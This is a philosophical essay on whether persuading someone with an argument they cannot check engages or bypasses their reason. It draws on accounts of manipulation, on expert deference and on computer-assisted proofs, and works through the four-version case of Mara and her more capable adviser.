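# Arguments a person cannot check, and whether they engage or bypass reason

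## What is an argument a person cannot check?

An argument is uncheckable for a person who lacks the time, knowledge or ability to assess whether it is sound. Most people meet such arguments often. For example, a surgeon explains why one operation is better than another, and the patient follows the explanation and finds it convincing but cannot tell whether it is right. Philosophers who study influence are interested in such cases because many of them distinguish manipulation from honest argument by whether the influence bypasses a person's reason or engages it. The patient did think about the surgeon's explanation, but might have thought just as hard about a bad one and been equally convinced, in which case it is unclear what the thinking contributed.

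### Valid, sound and accurate arguments

In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives a stock example: every human is a living being, every living being is mortal, and so every human is mortal.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Validity concerns only the connection between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have absurd premises and an absurd conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example in which every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore every toaster is a time-travel device.

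A sound argument, like the one about humans, is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion is always true. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion by luck, so finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article mistakenly presents as sound the argument that tigers are mammals, no mammals have scales, and therefore no tigers have scales. Pangolins are mammals and have scales, so the argument is unsound even though its conclusion is true. A reader who has never heard of pangolins would probably accept it.

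An accurate argument is one that is sound as stated, though it may leave out things that matter. Suppose a client asks for a south-facing flat near a station, and a letting agent argues that a particular flat has two of the things the client asked for because it faces south and is near a station. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the agent has not mentioned that the flat is damp. The argument is still sound, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when another is added, a property logicians call monotonicity. But the damp bears on whether to rent the flat, which is the question the client cares about.

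Most everyday arguments, unlike valid ones, make a conclusion likely rather than certain, and new information can weaken them. Valid arguments are still a better test for a theory of manipulation, because when one is also sound, nobody can blame the problem on bad logic or false premises.

### Between coercion and rational persuasion

*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) starts with two people who want Valerie's money, neither of whom manipulates her. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over, which is coercion. Rick, a charity worker, points out what he takes to be her moral reasons to help people in need, which is rational persuasion.

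Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as guilt trips, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the speaker's advice. Bioethicists often use the word for everything between the two, according to *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*. This use is very broad and seems to include dressing up for a job interview.

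Rational persuasion, at the other end of the range, has a more exact definition. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for it: the persuader causes another person to adopt an attitude; the persuader does this only by giving reasons for the attitude; the other person adopts it because they recognise at least some of those reasons; and the persuader intends all of this. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) shows why the definition includes recognition. If one person argues for higher taxes, and the other then does some reading and comes to support them for quite different reasons, the arguments have caused the change of mind but are not its basis.

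Recognising a reason takes what philosophers call rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes these roughly as the abilities to assess and revise beliefs using logic and new information, to weigh options by one's own values, and to act on the result. Many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses these capacities, meaning that it influences a person without engaging their rational capacities. They interpret "bypass" in several ways, and some rival accounts explain manipulation as trickery or pressure instead. The bypass view is attractive because it explains how manipulation differs from rational persuasion and fits the clearest examples, such as a subliminal advertisement, if one worked as well as is popularly believed.

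### How an argument gets out of reach

Sometimes the listener cannot verify the premises. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to a field of expertise and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. The novice may not understand the vocabulary, or may understand the statement but have nothing to test it against. Access to the means of testing it may not help much either. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, borrows an example from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagine a layperson given free use of an observatory. The layperson would not know how to use the instruments and might break them. If an observation did seem to contradict the astronomers, the layperson could rightly attribute it to their own mistake, as students do when they are learning to use laboratory equipment. Even an apparent refutation would therefore be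 weak evidence against the premise.

A person who accepts every premise of an argument may still be unable to check its steps, sometimes because there are too many. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, but they needed computers to do it. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) still describes that solution as controversial. A longer argument also gives a reader more chances to misjudge a step. Suppose a careful reader judges each step correctly 99 times in 100, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. Over 200 steps, that reader has only about a 13 per cent chance of judging them all correctly. At 999 times in 1,000, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, which most people would still not count as having checked a proof.

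The steps of an argument may also be too hard for a person to follow. Hardwig says he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, and he doubts he could ever understand the evidence for relativity, however much time and effort he spent. Or a person may understand the evidence but be unable to judge how well it supports the conclusion. For instance, Hardwig might understand a study of how mass media affect voters, but he doesn't know enough about social science research methods to judge its quality.

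Omissions are harder to deal with, because a listener can check every line of an argument and still miss them. Goldman notes that a novice is usually unaware of many of the considerations that would undercut an expert's argument, and of the replies that would undercut those considerations. McKenna describes a historian who argues for a favoured figure by selecting facts that make the figure look too good. Each fact may be true, so a reader who confirmed them one by one in the archive would become more confident without finding what the historian left out. Omissions can also arise when a speaker gives different arguments to different people. In an article on targeted messages, Mitchell argues that a communicator who does this selectively is liable to mislead people, even while using only rational persuasion. Someone who receives one set of arguments has little reason to suspect that a neighbour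 received another.

A person may also lack the time to check an argument. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt, and can readily imagine what it would take to get the evidence for any one such belief. Nobody could do it for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short." A listener in this position might be able to verify each premise and follow each step in a year, but have to decide by Friday. The listener can then check only a sample, which may miss the one place where the argument fails.

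Whether an argument can be checked depends on the listener. A surgeon's colleague can check an explanation that the patient cannot, though the patient might be able to after ten years of training. Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally hold a belief without being able to assess, or even understand, the expert's reasons for it, provided that the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons. Otherwise, a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and that share would increase as the culture's knowledge grew.

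### Mara and her adviser

A made-up case shows the difficulty for the bypassing view. Mara believes that she owes more to her family and neighbours than to strangers, and she has arranged much of her life around that belief. Her adviser is far better than she is at building, testing and choosing arguments (a capability gap). The adviser gives her a 200-step argument that she should stop putting her family and neighbours first. Mara spends a weekend on it. She cannot go through all of it carefully, but each step she looks at seems right, and she accepts the conclusion and begins to live differently.

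The case comes in four versions.

- **Version A.** The argument is sound. The adviser believes it, and says to Mara that she cannot check it.
- **Version B.** The argument is sound, but the adviser chose it only because it would work on her.
- **Version C.** The argument is sound, but the adviser has left out considerations that Mara would have weighed, such as how far her brother has come to depend on her.
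- **Version D.** The argument is unsound. Perhaps a word changes its meaning somewhere around step 140. To Mara it looks just like the argument in version A.

The case assumes that claims about what Mara should value can be true or false, which some philosophers deny, because otherwise the argument could not be sound. Its conclusion must also be read as saying that Mara has a strong reason to give up the priority. If it meant that she should give it up once everything has been taken into account, a sound argument would already have settled the matter. Her brother could not change that, and version C would make no sense. Mara can have a strong reason to give up the priority and also have reasons to keep it. Deciding between them is a further step, which she takes without knowing about one of the reasons to keep it.

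A cynical adviser may give a good argument, as in Version B, though a bad one might seem more likely. Gorin explains that someone who cares only about whether a reason will move the listener will use a good reason whenever it works better, but that it is good is incidental to them.

Mara reads the steps, looks for mistakes, compares the premises with other things she believes, weighs the conclusion against her attachment to the people around her, and acts on what she decides. This is different from deference, which would be simply accepting the conclusion because the adviser asserts it. She seems to use every capacity on Gorin's list, and she does so in version D as much as in version A, because she can see no difference between them.

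Mitchell and Douglas's conditions do not obviously separate the versions either. In A, B and C the adviser gives Mara nothing but reasons, she changes her mind because of them, and the adviser means her to. Whether D qualifies depends on whether a plausible but faulty step counts as a reason. People who have used the definition do not seem to think that *recognising* a reason requires being able to tell it from a convincing fake. That would be a demanding standard, and Mara would not meet it in any version. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, imagines someone searching online for a healthier diet. One camp insists that LDL cholesterol is the blood marker to watch, another insists that it is the ratio of triglycerides to HDL, and both cite scientific studies. The reader is no medical expert and cannot weigh the two sets of studies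 against each other, so the choice may depend on something as minor as which camp the reader came across first. Marin still counts the result as rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's conditions.

Many people will still feel that the adviser manipulates Mara in version B, or in C, or in D if the adviser knows about the faulty step. If they are right about even one of these, and manipulation works by bypassing reason, the adviser must have bypassed some part of Mara's reason. But she deliberated in all four versions, so which part could that be?

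## What would it mean for an influence to bypass reason?

Whether the adviser bypassed some part of Mara's reason depends on what reason includes and what counts as bypassing it. Gorin's list of rational capacities includes assessing beliefs, weighing options, acting on the result, and adjusting one's values and preferences in light of new information, so a person can use reason to give up a value as well as to pursue one. Few people are likely to dispute the list, though Gorin does not offer it as complete.

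"Bypassing" is harder to define, and philosophers have stretched it to cover influences as different as brainwashing and nagging. They usually offer it as a necessary condition for manipulation. If the adviser did not bypass Mara's reason, there was no manipulation. Even if the adviser did, manipulation may also require something else, such as intent.

### Influence that never engages reason

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses a person's reason only if it does not engage their rational capacities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions subliminal messages, hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, but warns that people wildly exaggerate how well such techniques work. *Manipulative Actions* (1996), by Robert Noggle, repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon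 had him lecturing from the hallway.

Gorin retells a more drastic example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists, who find out what motivates her and then brainwash her, giving her the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and removing the values that had held her back. Like Mara, Beth ends up with different values and a different life. Mara spent a weekend thinking through her change, but Beth's reasoning contributed nothing to hers.

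Unlike what happened to Beth, most manipulation depends on the victim's ability to reason. In a case that Gorin calls Election, a presidential candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical that God exists. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters, but he needed their rational capacities to do it. They have to infer from the quotations that he is like them, and then treat this as a reason to vote for him. Jones would have no reason to quote Scripture if he thought they couldn't make this inference.

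It also takes very little to engage someone's reason. Todd points out that even coercion goes through the target's rational capacities, in the sense that it tries to overwhelm them. Cody's threat to kill Valerie works because she can see what will happen if she keeps her money. The adviser engages Mara's reason in all four versions of her case, even in version D, where the adviser put the faulty step there on purpose.

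### Motives a person is unaware of

The philosopher Eric Cave has a slightly looser idea, which he calls motive manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cave separates a person's concerns, which are the things they consciously favour, from their unconscious motives, and motive manipulation works on the unconscious motives. In his example, someone who has grudgingly agreed to go to the opening of a play with a friend sets off the friend's unconscious compulsion to check the stove when they are halfway to the theatre. The friend turns back and they miss the play, as the reluctant person intended.

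Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this, and a guilt trip can work differently. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice knows that she does not want to frighten her parents, so the motive Mike works on is conscious.

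Mara's motives are also conscious, as far as we are told. In Version B, the adviser chose the argument because it would work on her, but we are not told why it would work. If she had a resentment of her brother that she had never admitted to herself, and the adviser picked an argument that would give it an outlet, Cave's description would fit even though the argument was sound. Without such an addition, the adviser does not bypass her reason in any version.

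### Hidden influence

Many philosophers think that what matters is whether the person can see the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware gave an early account, which Noggle (2021) describes in *Manipulation in Politics*. It sets four conditions for saying that A manipulated B. First, A changes B's tastes, values or way of life, or what B chooses and why. Second, A limits or "structures" B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes. Third, B does not know or does not understand how A is affecting the choice. Fourth, people would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results.

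The best-known version is more recent and comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, where Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) write that "manipulation is hidden influence." In their fuller definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They apply this definition to two ways of getting people to eat better. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it works openly and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts the salads at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on customers not noticing why they reached for one, though Susser and colleagues add that it may still be justified.

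This account keeps a clear connection with reason, since people cannot reflect critically on something they have not noticed. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion and from persuasion by argument. People usually know when someone is threatening them or arguing with them, but they tend to learn only afterwards that someone manipulated them. Klenk, who rejects the account, grants that manipulation is hard to distinguish from coercion without it.

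Nagging is the obvious problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A child who keeps asking for ice cream hides nothing, and the parent who gives in knows why. Janice may see through her father just as easily. Susser and colleagues reply that guilt trips and temptations that seem open are usually attempts at hidden influence that the manipulator has failed to hide. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, so strictly speaking the manipulation has not succeeded.

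The reply suits some cases better than others. Klenk imagines a car salesperson who tells a customer to think about what colleagues would say if they saw that car. If the customer sees through this and walks away, it seems right to call it a failed attempt. But if the customer sees through it and buys the car anyway, out of pride, it is hard to see what failed. And a nagging child never tries to hide anything. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, an act stops being manipulation when the victim uncovers it by luck, even though the manipulator has done exactly the same thing. Susser and colleagues can answer some of this by distinguishing attempted from successful manipulation, but that doesn't account for people who notice the influence and give in.

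Whether the influence on Mara is hidden depends largely on what she can notice. In version A, she knows that an argument is changing her mind, and the adviser has told her that she cannot check it, so the influence is about as open as it could be. Version B is less clear because she does not know how the adviser selected the argument. The selection explains why she received this argument, but perhaps not why she accepted it. Under Ware's standard, which concerns whether she understands how the adviser affects her choice, the selection probably counts as hidden. It may not under the standard of Susser and colleagues, which concerns what affected her decision and whether the adviser exploited a weakness.

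Ware's conditions fit version C well, because the adviser withholds information. The test of what Mara could easily become aware of gives a stranger result. She could easily learn how far her brother depends on her by calling him, but she has no reason to call. Examining her own decision wouldn't reveal it either, because his dependence on her was never part of her reasoning.

In version D, the influence on Mara is hidden, even though it is on the page in front of her. She believes that step 141 follows from step 139, but it only seems to because an ambiguous word changes meaning, and she could not easily find this out. A trained logician might spot it in ten minutes, so the adviser could give both of them the same argument with the same intentions and manipulate only Mara. That may be the right result, since she is the one who cannot defend herself. But an adviser who had missed the change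 of meaning would not be manipulating her, because Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional.

### Hidden intentions

Perhaps an influence can bypass reason even in plain view, as long as its purpose is hidden. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Shakespeare's Iago is an example, since Othello hears everything Iago says but takes him for a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such deception might bypass reason because a person who does not know someone's real aim may never think about whether to resist.

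Whitfield (2022) similarly argues in *On the concept of political manipulation* that a manipulator intentionally tries to get someone to want, intend or do something different from what the manipulator thinks that person already wants or intends, using methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. One of his opening examples is a lobbying group that prints its marketing to look like utility bills so that people will open it.

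Nagging is just as much of a problem here, because the child hides neither the intention nor the method. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, adds several cases. In one, a couple are discussing whether to go camping, and the partner who wants to go asks the children who else does. The children cheer. The other partner sees what has happened and agrees to go rather than disappoint them.

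Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but asks whether the manipulator could be fully explicit and still succeed. The question is fair, since a mother who announced that she was about to make her daughter feel guilty would probably spoil the effect. Cohen replies that announcing a guilt trip is different from carrying one out, so it is no surprise if the announcement has less effect. He also mentions open-label placebos, which evidence suggests can work even though doctors tell patients that the pills are placebos. This second reply is weaker, because the doctor's openness is a large part of what makes it odd to call the treatment manipulation.

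Bělohrad's other defence is that the influence is really coercion when the victim can see what is going on and still cannot resist. Cohen's answer is convincing. If open seduction were coercion, anyone sued over an affair could escape blame by showing that the seduction was obvious. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to call on doctors. The doctors know why the representatives have come and still prescribe more of the company's drugs, but nobody would say they are forced to. Whitfield's fallback is to require only that the intentions be plausibly deniable, but Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible.

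A 200-step argument makes it easy for the adviser to deny any intent to mislead. In version C the adviser can say they forgot about the brother, and in version D that they also missed the change of meaning. Even a logician who found the change could not tell from the text whether it was deliberate. So on Whitfield's view both versions may be manipulation if the adviser meant to mislead Mara. Version A is not, because the adviser is open with her.

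Version B depends on what the adviser lets Mara believe. Cohen notes that keeping quiet about one's intentions is not always deception, and quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can become deception where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. An adviser probably has such a duty. If the adviser had said, "I chose this argument because it will work on you," the intention would not have been hidden, but the argument would have been the same. Mara might then have read it more suspiciously or taken it to somebody else. Taking it to somebody else would have done more good, because suspicion does not help much with steps she cannot assess.

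### Non-rational influence

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, suggests a reading loose enough to include nagging. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation, he writes, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." The victim may deliberate at length and notice everything, but something other than reasons influences the deliberation. For example, a parent may give in to a child's eleventh request for ice cream even though it offers no reason that the first did not.

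Many harmless influences are also non-rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking. A photograph of a diseased lung may help a smoker quit even if it teaches the smoker nothing new, but the photograph is not obviously manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview is even more innocent. Candidates do it to make an impression, though one day's clothes are very little evidence of what they are like the rest of the year. Todd makes the same point about wearing cologne on a date, and suggests that it does not seem manipulative because it usually requires no special knowledge of the other person and because everyone who goes on dates knows that people do it. Neither reason has much to do with whether the cologne bypasses anyone's reason.

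One response is to accept that many kinds of influence bypass reason. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) defends a right to form one's attitudes in the light of reasons, which protects people from brain surgery without consent and from advertising and nudges that give no reasons. This is a claim about what people may do to each other rather than about the meaning of "manipulation". Still, someone who accepted it might say that all non-rational influence is at least a little suspect, and would then have to say whether that includes wearing a suit to an interview.

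Another response is to broaden what counts as reason to include some emotions. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that emotions can be rational responses to the world, as anger at an injustice is. A smoker's evidence may likewise support fear of lung cancer. But then some appeals to emotion will be rational and others manipulative, and people wanted to use the idea of bypassing reason to tell the two apart.

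In Mara's case, it is hard to say what counts as a non-rational influence, because she receives only an argument. The ambiguous word at step 140 in version D seems a good candidate, since she takes it for a reason and it is not a reason for anything. But the argument's length and the adviser's fluency may also impress her. These are not reasons for the conclusion either, and they are just as impressive when the argument is sound. If they count, the adviser bypasses her reason even in version A, despite only giving her a good argument and warning her that she could not check it. Raz's word "perverts" does not settle which influences count, because it presupposes a standard for how Mara ought to reach her decisions.

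### Subverting reason

In Election, Jones engaged the voters' rational capacities, but he wanted them to vote in a way that they probably would not have if they had been better informed. A defender of the bypassing view can therefore try to rescue it by saying that he *subverted* those capacities, meaning that he used them but kept them from working properly. This leads to what Gorin calls the Bypass or Subvert View, which holds that manipulation necessarily either bypasses or subverts the rational capacities of the person it influences. Gorin thinks this is the dominant view, if there is one. It overlaps with the hidden-influence account, since Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, had already described hidden influence as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power."

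Gorin tries out three definitions of subversion. One is **active interference**, in which the manipulator directly produces a state of mind that prevents the person's rational capacities from functioning properly. In the stove case, which Gorin calls Theater, the compulsion prevents the friend from acting on a decision to see the play. In another case, Legislation, officials want a law that will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their backers. They frighten the public through a compliant media, then present the law as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. The citizens cannot assess the law properly because fear makes them give too much weight to anything that promises safety.

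Sometimes, though, a manipulator exploits a weakness that is already there. In the case Gorin calls Futile Treatment, Ms Jackson is ninety and has at most six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that will not kill her, because she believes that no attempt to improve her health or extend her life is futile. Dr Rasmussin does not intend to provide it, but he does not want to hurt her by saying why. He knows that people react differently to the same figures when they are worded differently. So he tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. He has changed her mind just by choosing between two true statements, without terrifying her or triggering a compulsion.

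**Narrow purpose subversion** covers this case. The manipulator changes what someone does through a process that prevents the person's rational capacities from fulfilling their function, which is to help people achieve their own ends, given their beliefs, values and preferences. Ms Jackson wants to live as long and as well as possible. Her own values made it rational for her to insist on the treatment, but she gave it up because of how the doctor presented a number.

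Gorin thinks this definition still leaves out some manipulation. A doctor might use the same framing trick to get a severely depressed patient to make a choice that fits the patient's own considered judgement but that the depression makes difficult. The trick then substitutes for the patient's reason. Gorin believes this is manipulation and that there is nothing wrong with it, though some people will say it is not manipulation because it is not wrong.

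The definition also concerns only whether people's actions fit the attitudes they already have, so a manipulator who exploits someone's false beliefs may not subvert anything. **Wide purpose subversion**, which Gorin labels "Wide Purpose Interference", deals with this by redefining the function of rational capacities as guiding people towards what they really have reason to do, whether or not their current beliefs and preferences reflect it. This is close to Claudia Mills's view that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin amends it to include manipulators who exploit a mistake the victim is already making.

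The adviser does not actively interfere with Mara in any version, as she is calm throughout and nobody has set off a compulsion. Under the narrow definition, the versions differ. In versions A and B, a sound argument leads her to revise a value, which is one of the things her rational capacities are for. Version C resembles Futile Treatment in that her values might not have supported her decision if the adviser had put the matter differently. But Ms Jackson had all the relevant figures and Mara does not, so the result for version C depends on whether depriving someone's reason of material counts as impeding it. The worry about Election suggests that it does.

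In version D, the result depends on where the argument goes wrong. If a word changes meaning, Mara abandons a priority she cares about because of a step that does not follow, and this clearly impedes her reason. If instead every step follows but one premise is false, and Mara believed that premise long before she met the adviser, her new life would fit her existing beliefs. Under the narrow definition, it is then hard to say that anything has impeded her reason.

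Under the wide definition, the adviser subverts her reason in version D either way, because a defective argument is no guide to what she has reason to do. Even if the conclusion is true, she would have reached it by luck. The adviser doesn't subvert her reason in versions A and B, because the argument is sound and guides her towards a reason she really has. The adviser's cynicism in version B doesn't change that. In version C, the adviser subverts her reason if her brother's dependence on her would have outweighed the reason the adviser gave, because leaving it out then leads her away from what she has most reason to do.

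The wide definition is the first to separate version A from version D by the quality of the argument alone. Under this definition, whether the adviser has subverted Mara's reason would depend on a fact about step 140 that she could not discover by reading more carefully. An adviser who made an honest mistake would subvert her reason as much as one who made the error deliberately, though only the second would be a manipulator.

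None of this will satisfy people who feel that the adviser manipulates Mara in version B. Gorin agrees with them and rejects the Bypass or Subvert View altogether, citing cases in which manipulators use only good reasons and sound arguments.

### Too little or too much

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in March 2026, presents a dilemma. If "bypassing" is meant literally, it leaves out many real cases of manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers wearing a clean shirt to an interview and warning people about smoking. Counting some emotional appeals as rational avoids the second problem but brings back the question of which emotional appeals are manipulative. The entry leaves open whether somebody will find a better definition, but says there is still something compelling in the idea that manipulation is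 hostile to reason.

Mara's case raises both sides of the dilemma even though it involves no appeal to emotion. If "bypassing" is read literally, it excludes even the adviser in version D, who deliberately plants a bad step. If it is read loosely enough to include being impressed by a long argument, it includes the honest adviser in version A. A theory that could separate good emotional appeals from bad ones would not help with either version, because every step Mara looks at seems right to her. To help, it would have to separate the steps that seem right because they are right from those that would have seemed right to her whether or not they were.

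## What is a listener's reason doing when it accepts an argument it cannot check?

Mara probably did not accept all 200 steps of the adviser's argument in the same way. If she read 60 of them closely, she accepted those because she followed them, but she must have accepted the other 140 on some other basis. She may have trusted the adviser, or felt that anything so long and well written was probably right. Following steps, deferring to the arguer and relying on cues such as fluency use different parts of a person's reason, and most people who accept an argument they cannot check probably do a bit of each.

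### Following one step at a time

To check a step, Mara holds in mind the earlier steps it depends on and asks whether they could all be true and the new step false. If she can't see how, she accepts the new step. By step 150, she remembers that she accepted step 12 but not why.

Philosophers disagree about what this memory contributes. According to *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, Roderick Chisholm thought that anyone who reaches a conclusion through a long series of individually obvious steps has to rely on memory, and so does not know the conclusion *a priori*, meaning by reason alone. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains that Tyler Burge instead considers memory in such reasoning "purely preservative", because it keeps an earlier result available without adding to the case for it. So on Burge's view, Mara can rely on step 12 without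 first having evidence that her memory is good. He calls this an entitlement. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding*, a person has a justification when she can cite good reasons for a belief, but she can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any. Mara would lose her entitlement if she learned that her memory had been unreliable all weekend.

Mara uses a good deal of her reason when she follows the steps of an argument, but she may not see how the argument works as a whole. She may not know which premises matter most, or whether the same reasoning would also prove something absurd.

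A familiar trick proof shows why this matters. Let *a* and *b* be the same number, other than zero. Then *a*² = *ab*, so *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*², or (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* equals *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. Many schoolchildren can follow every line without noticing that the cancellation divides by zero, which is not allowed. They reject the proof anyway because they know that 2 is not 1. Mara has a weaker version of this check. The conclusion conflicts with her belief that she owes more to her family and neighbours, so she could suspect that a step is wrong. But she is less certain of that belief than of arithmetic, and it is the belief the adviser is asking her to reconsider.

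A listener could find every step of a 200-step argument convincing and still reasonably doubt the conclusion, because even small chances of error add up across the steps. Thinking "I agreed with every step, so I have to agree with the conclusion" is a mistake, though a very natural one.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians sometimes have to decide whether to accept a proof that no person can check in full. The best-known example is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) recounts how they reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and used a computer to check each one. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) describes a far larger one, a 200-terabyte proof about whole numbers that a computer program generated. People can inspect any small part of it, but nobody could read it all.

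In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that computer proofs had changed what mathematical knowledge is. Anyone who believes the four-colour theorem because of Appel and Haken's proof also relies on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably give true results. That premise is about equipment, and people can only learn from experience whether it is true, just as they learn whether a thermometer is reliable. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem, but our knowledge of it is empirical.

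Burge replies by returning to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may wonder whether she has already proved some smaller result, and remember that she has. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, not on an experiment on her brain, and her proof contains no premise about how good her memory is. Burge thinks a computer can play the same role as memory. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with him about the four-colour theorem because Appel and Haken's program simply automated human reasoning. It went through the cases as they would have, only faster, and in principle they could have said at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing. They were entitled to the result unless they had some reason to think the computer was malfunctioning.

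Duede and Davey do not extend this to today's large language models, whose workings are too opaque for anyone to say that the model is carrying out the user's own reasoning. A good record would still be evidence that such a model was right, but the evidence would be of Tymoczko's empirical kind. (They think that a program that checks proofs in a way people understand can get round the problem.)

Mara is more like someone using an opaque model. Appel and Haken designed the procedure that the computer followed, but Mara did not design the adviser's procedure and does not know how the adviser chose the steps. She therefore cannot treat the 140 steps she skipped as her own reasoning done by somebody else.

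Burge would still grant Mara some entitlement, because he thinks that people are also entitled to accept what others tell them. Malmgren describes his analogy between remembering a result and learning one from another person. In Burge's view, someone who understands what another person presents as true may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Mara knows of no such reasons, since she does not know about the adviser's motives in version B, the omission in version C or the faulty step in version D. So she seems entitled to accept the argument in all four versions. If so, we can tell from her entitlement that she has behaved reasonably, but not whether the adviser has.

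It also doesn't give her any understanding of why the conclusion is true. The mathematician Bill Thurston thought that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true. Fifty years on, Cook writes that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but that nobody has found a proof that shows why four colours are always enough.

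### Taking the arguer's word for it

Experts also believe proofs they have not checked. The computer scientist Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, tends to believe that Appel and Haken's proof is correct, but admits to having no first-hand knowledge of it. Lipton knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and admires Haken for crediting earlier mathematicians with four-fifths of the work. "Someone like that deserves to be right," Lipton writes. The remark is partly a joke, but it is also a fair description of deference, since Lipton's reasons are about the people involved and one of them, Haken's modesty, has very little to do with graph theory.

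Hardwig argues that reasons about people can be good reasons. A patient who defers to a surgeon has evidence that the surgeon has done the training and research needed to know which operation is better. Hardwig thinks this is not evidence about the operations themselves, since hearing that the surgeon has made a case for one of them doesn't strengthen that case. Many people would say it is evidence, because surgeons who recommend an operation are more often right than wrong. Hardwig expects this objection and replies that it matters little, as long as we accept that the patient's reasons depend on the surgeon's.

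In Hardwig's view, a layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is a good one. If a surgeon considers a patient's objection and rejects it, the patient may have to accept that it is a bad objection "even though it still seems good to him." This seems to leave the patient open to bullying, but Hardwig says he can reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that the surgeon stands to gain from the operation, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another surgeon, who can test the argument itself. If the experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement or, if that is impossible, admit to choosing on non-rational grounds.

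When Mara defers, she uses her ability to judge people. She can consider the adviser's record, what the adviser stands to gain and what other competent people think. She does not use her ability to assess the argument, and its 200 steps matter only as a sign that the adviser has done some work. In versions B and C, and in version D if the adviser planted the faulty step, the most useful fact she could learn is about the adviser, and another weekend with the text would probably not reveal it.

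Experts defer to one another too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data for it. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and anyone who tried would have found the results out of date long before finishing.

Some philosophers go further than Hardwig. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* argues that laypeople should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject. Zagzebski denies that such deference conflicts with thinking for oneself, writing that "believing on authority is a demand of conscientious self-governance." On her view, a person who sincerely judges that someone else is more likely to be right would be ignoring her own judgement if she did not defer. This defence works best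 when the person has made that judgement. Mara may never have asked herself how reliable the adviser is, since she thought she was judging the argument.

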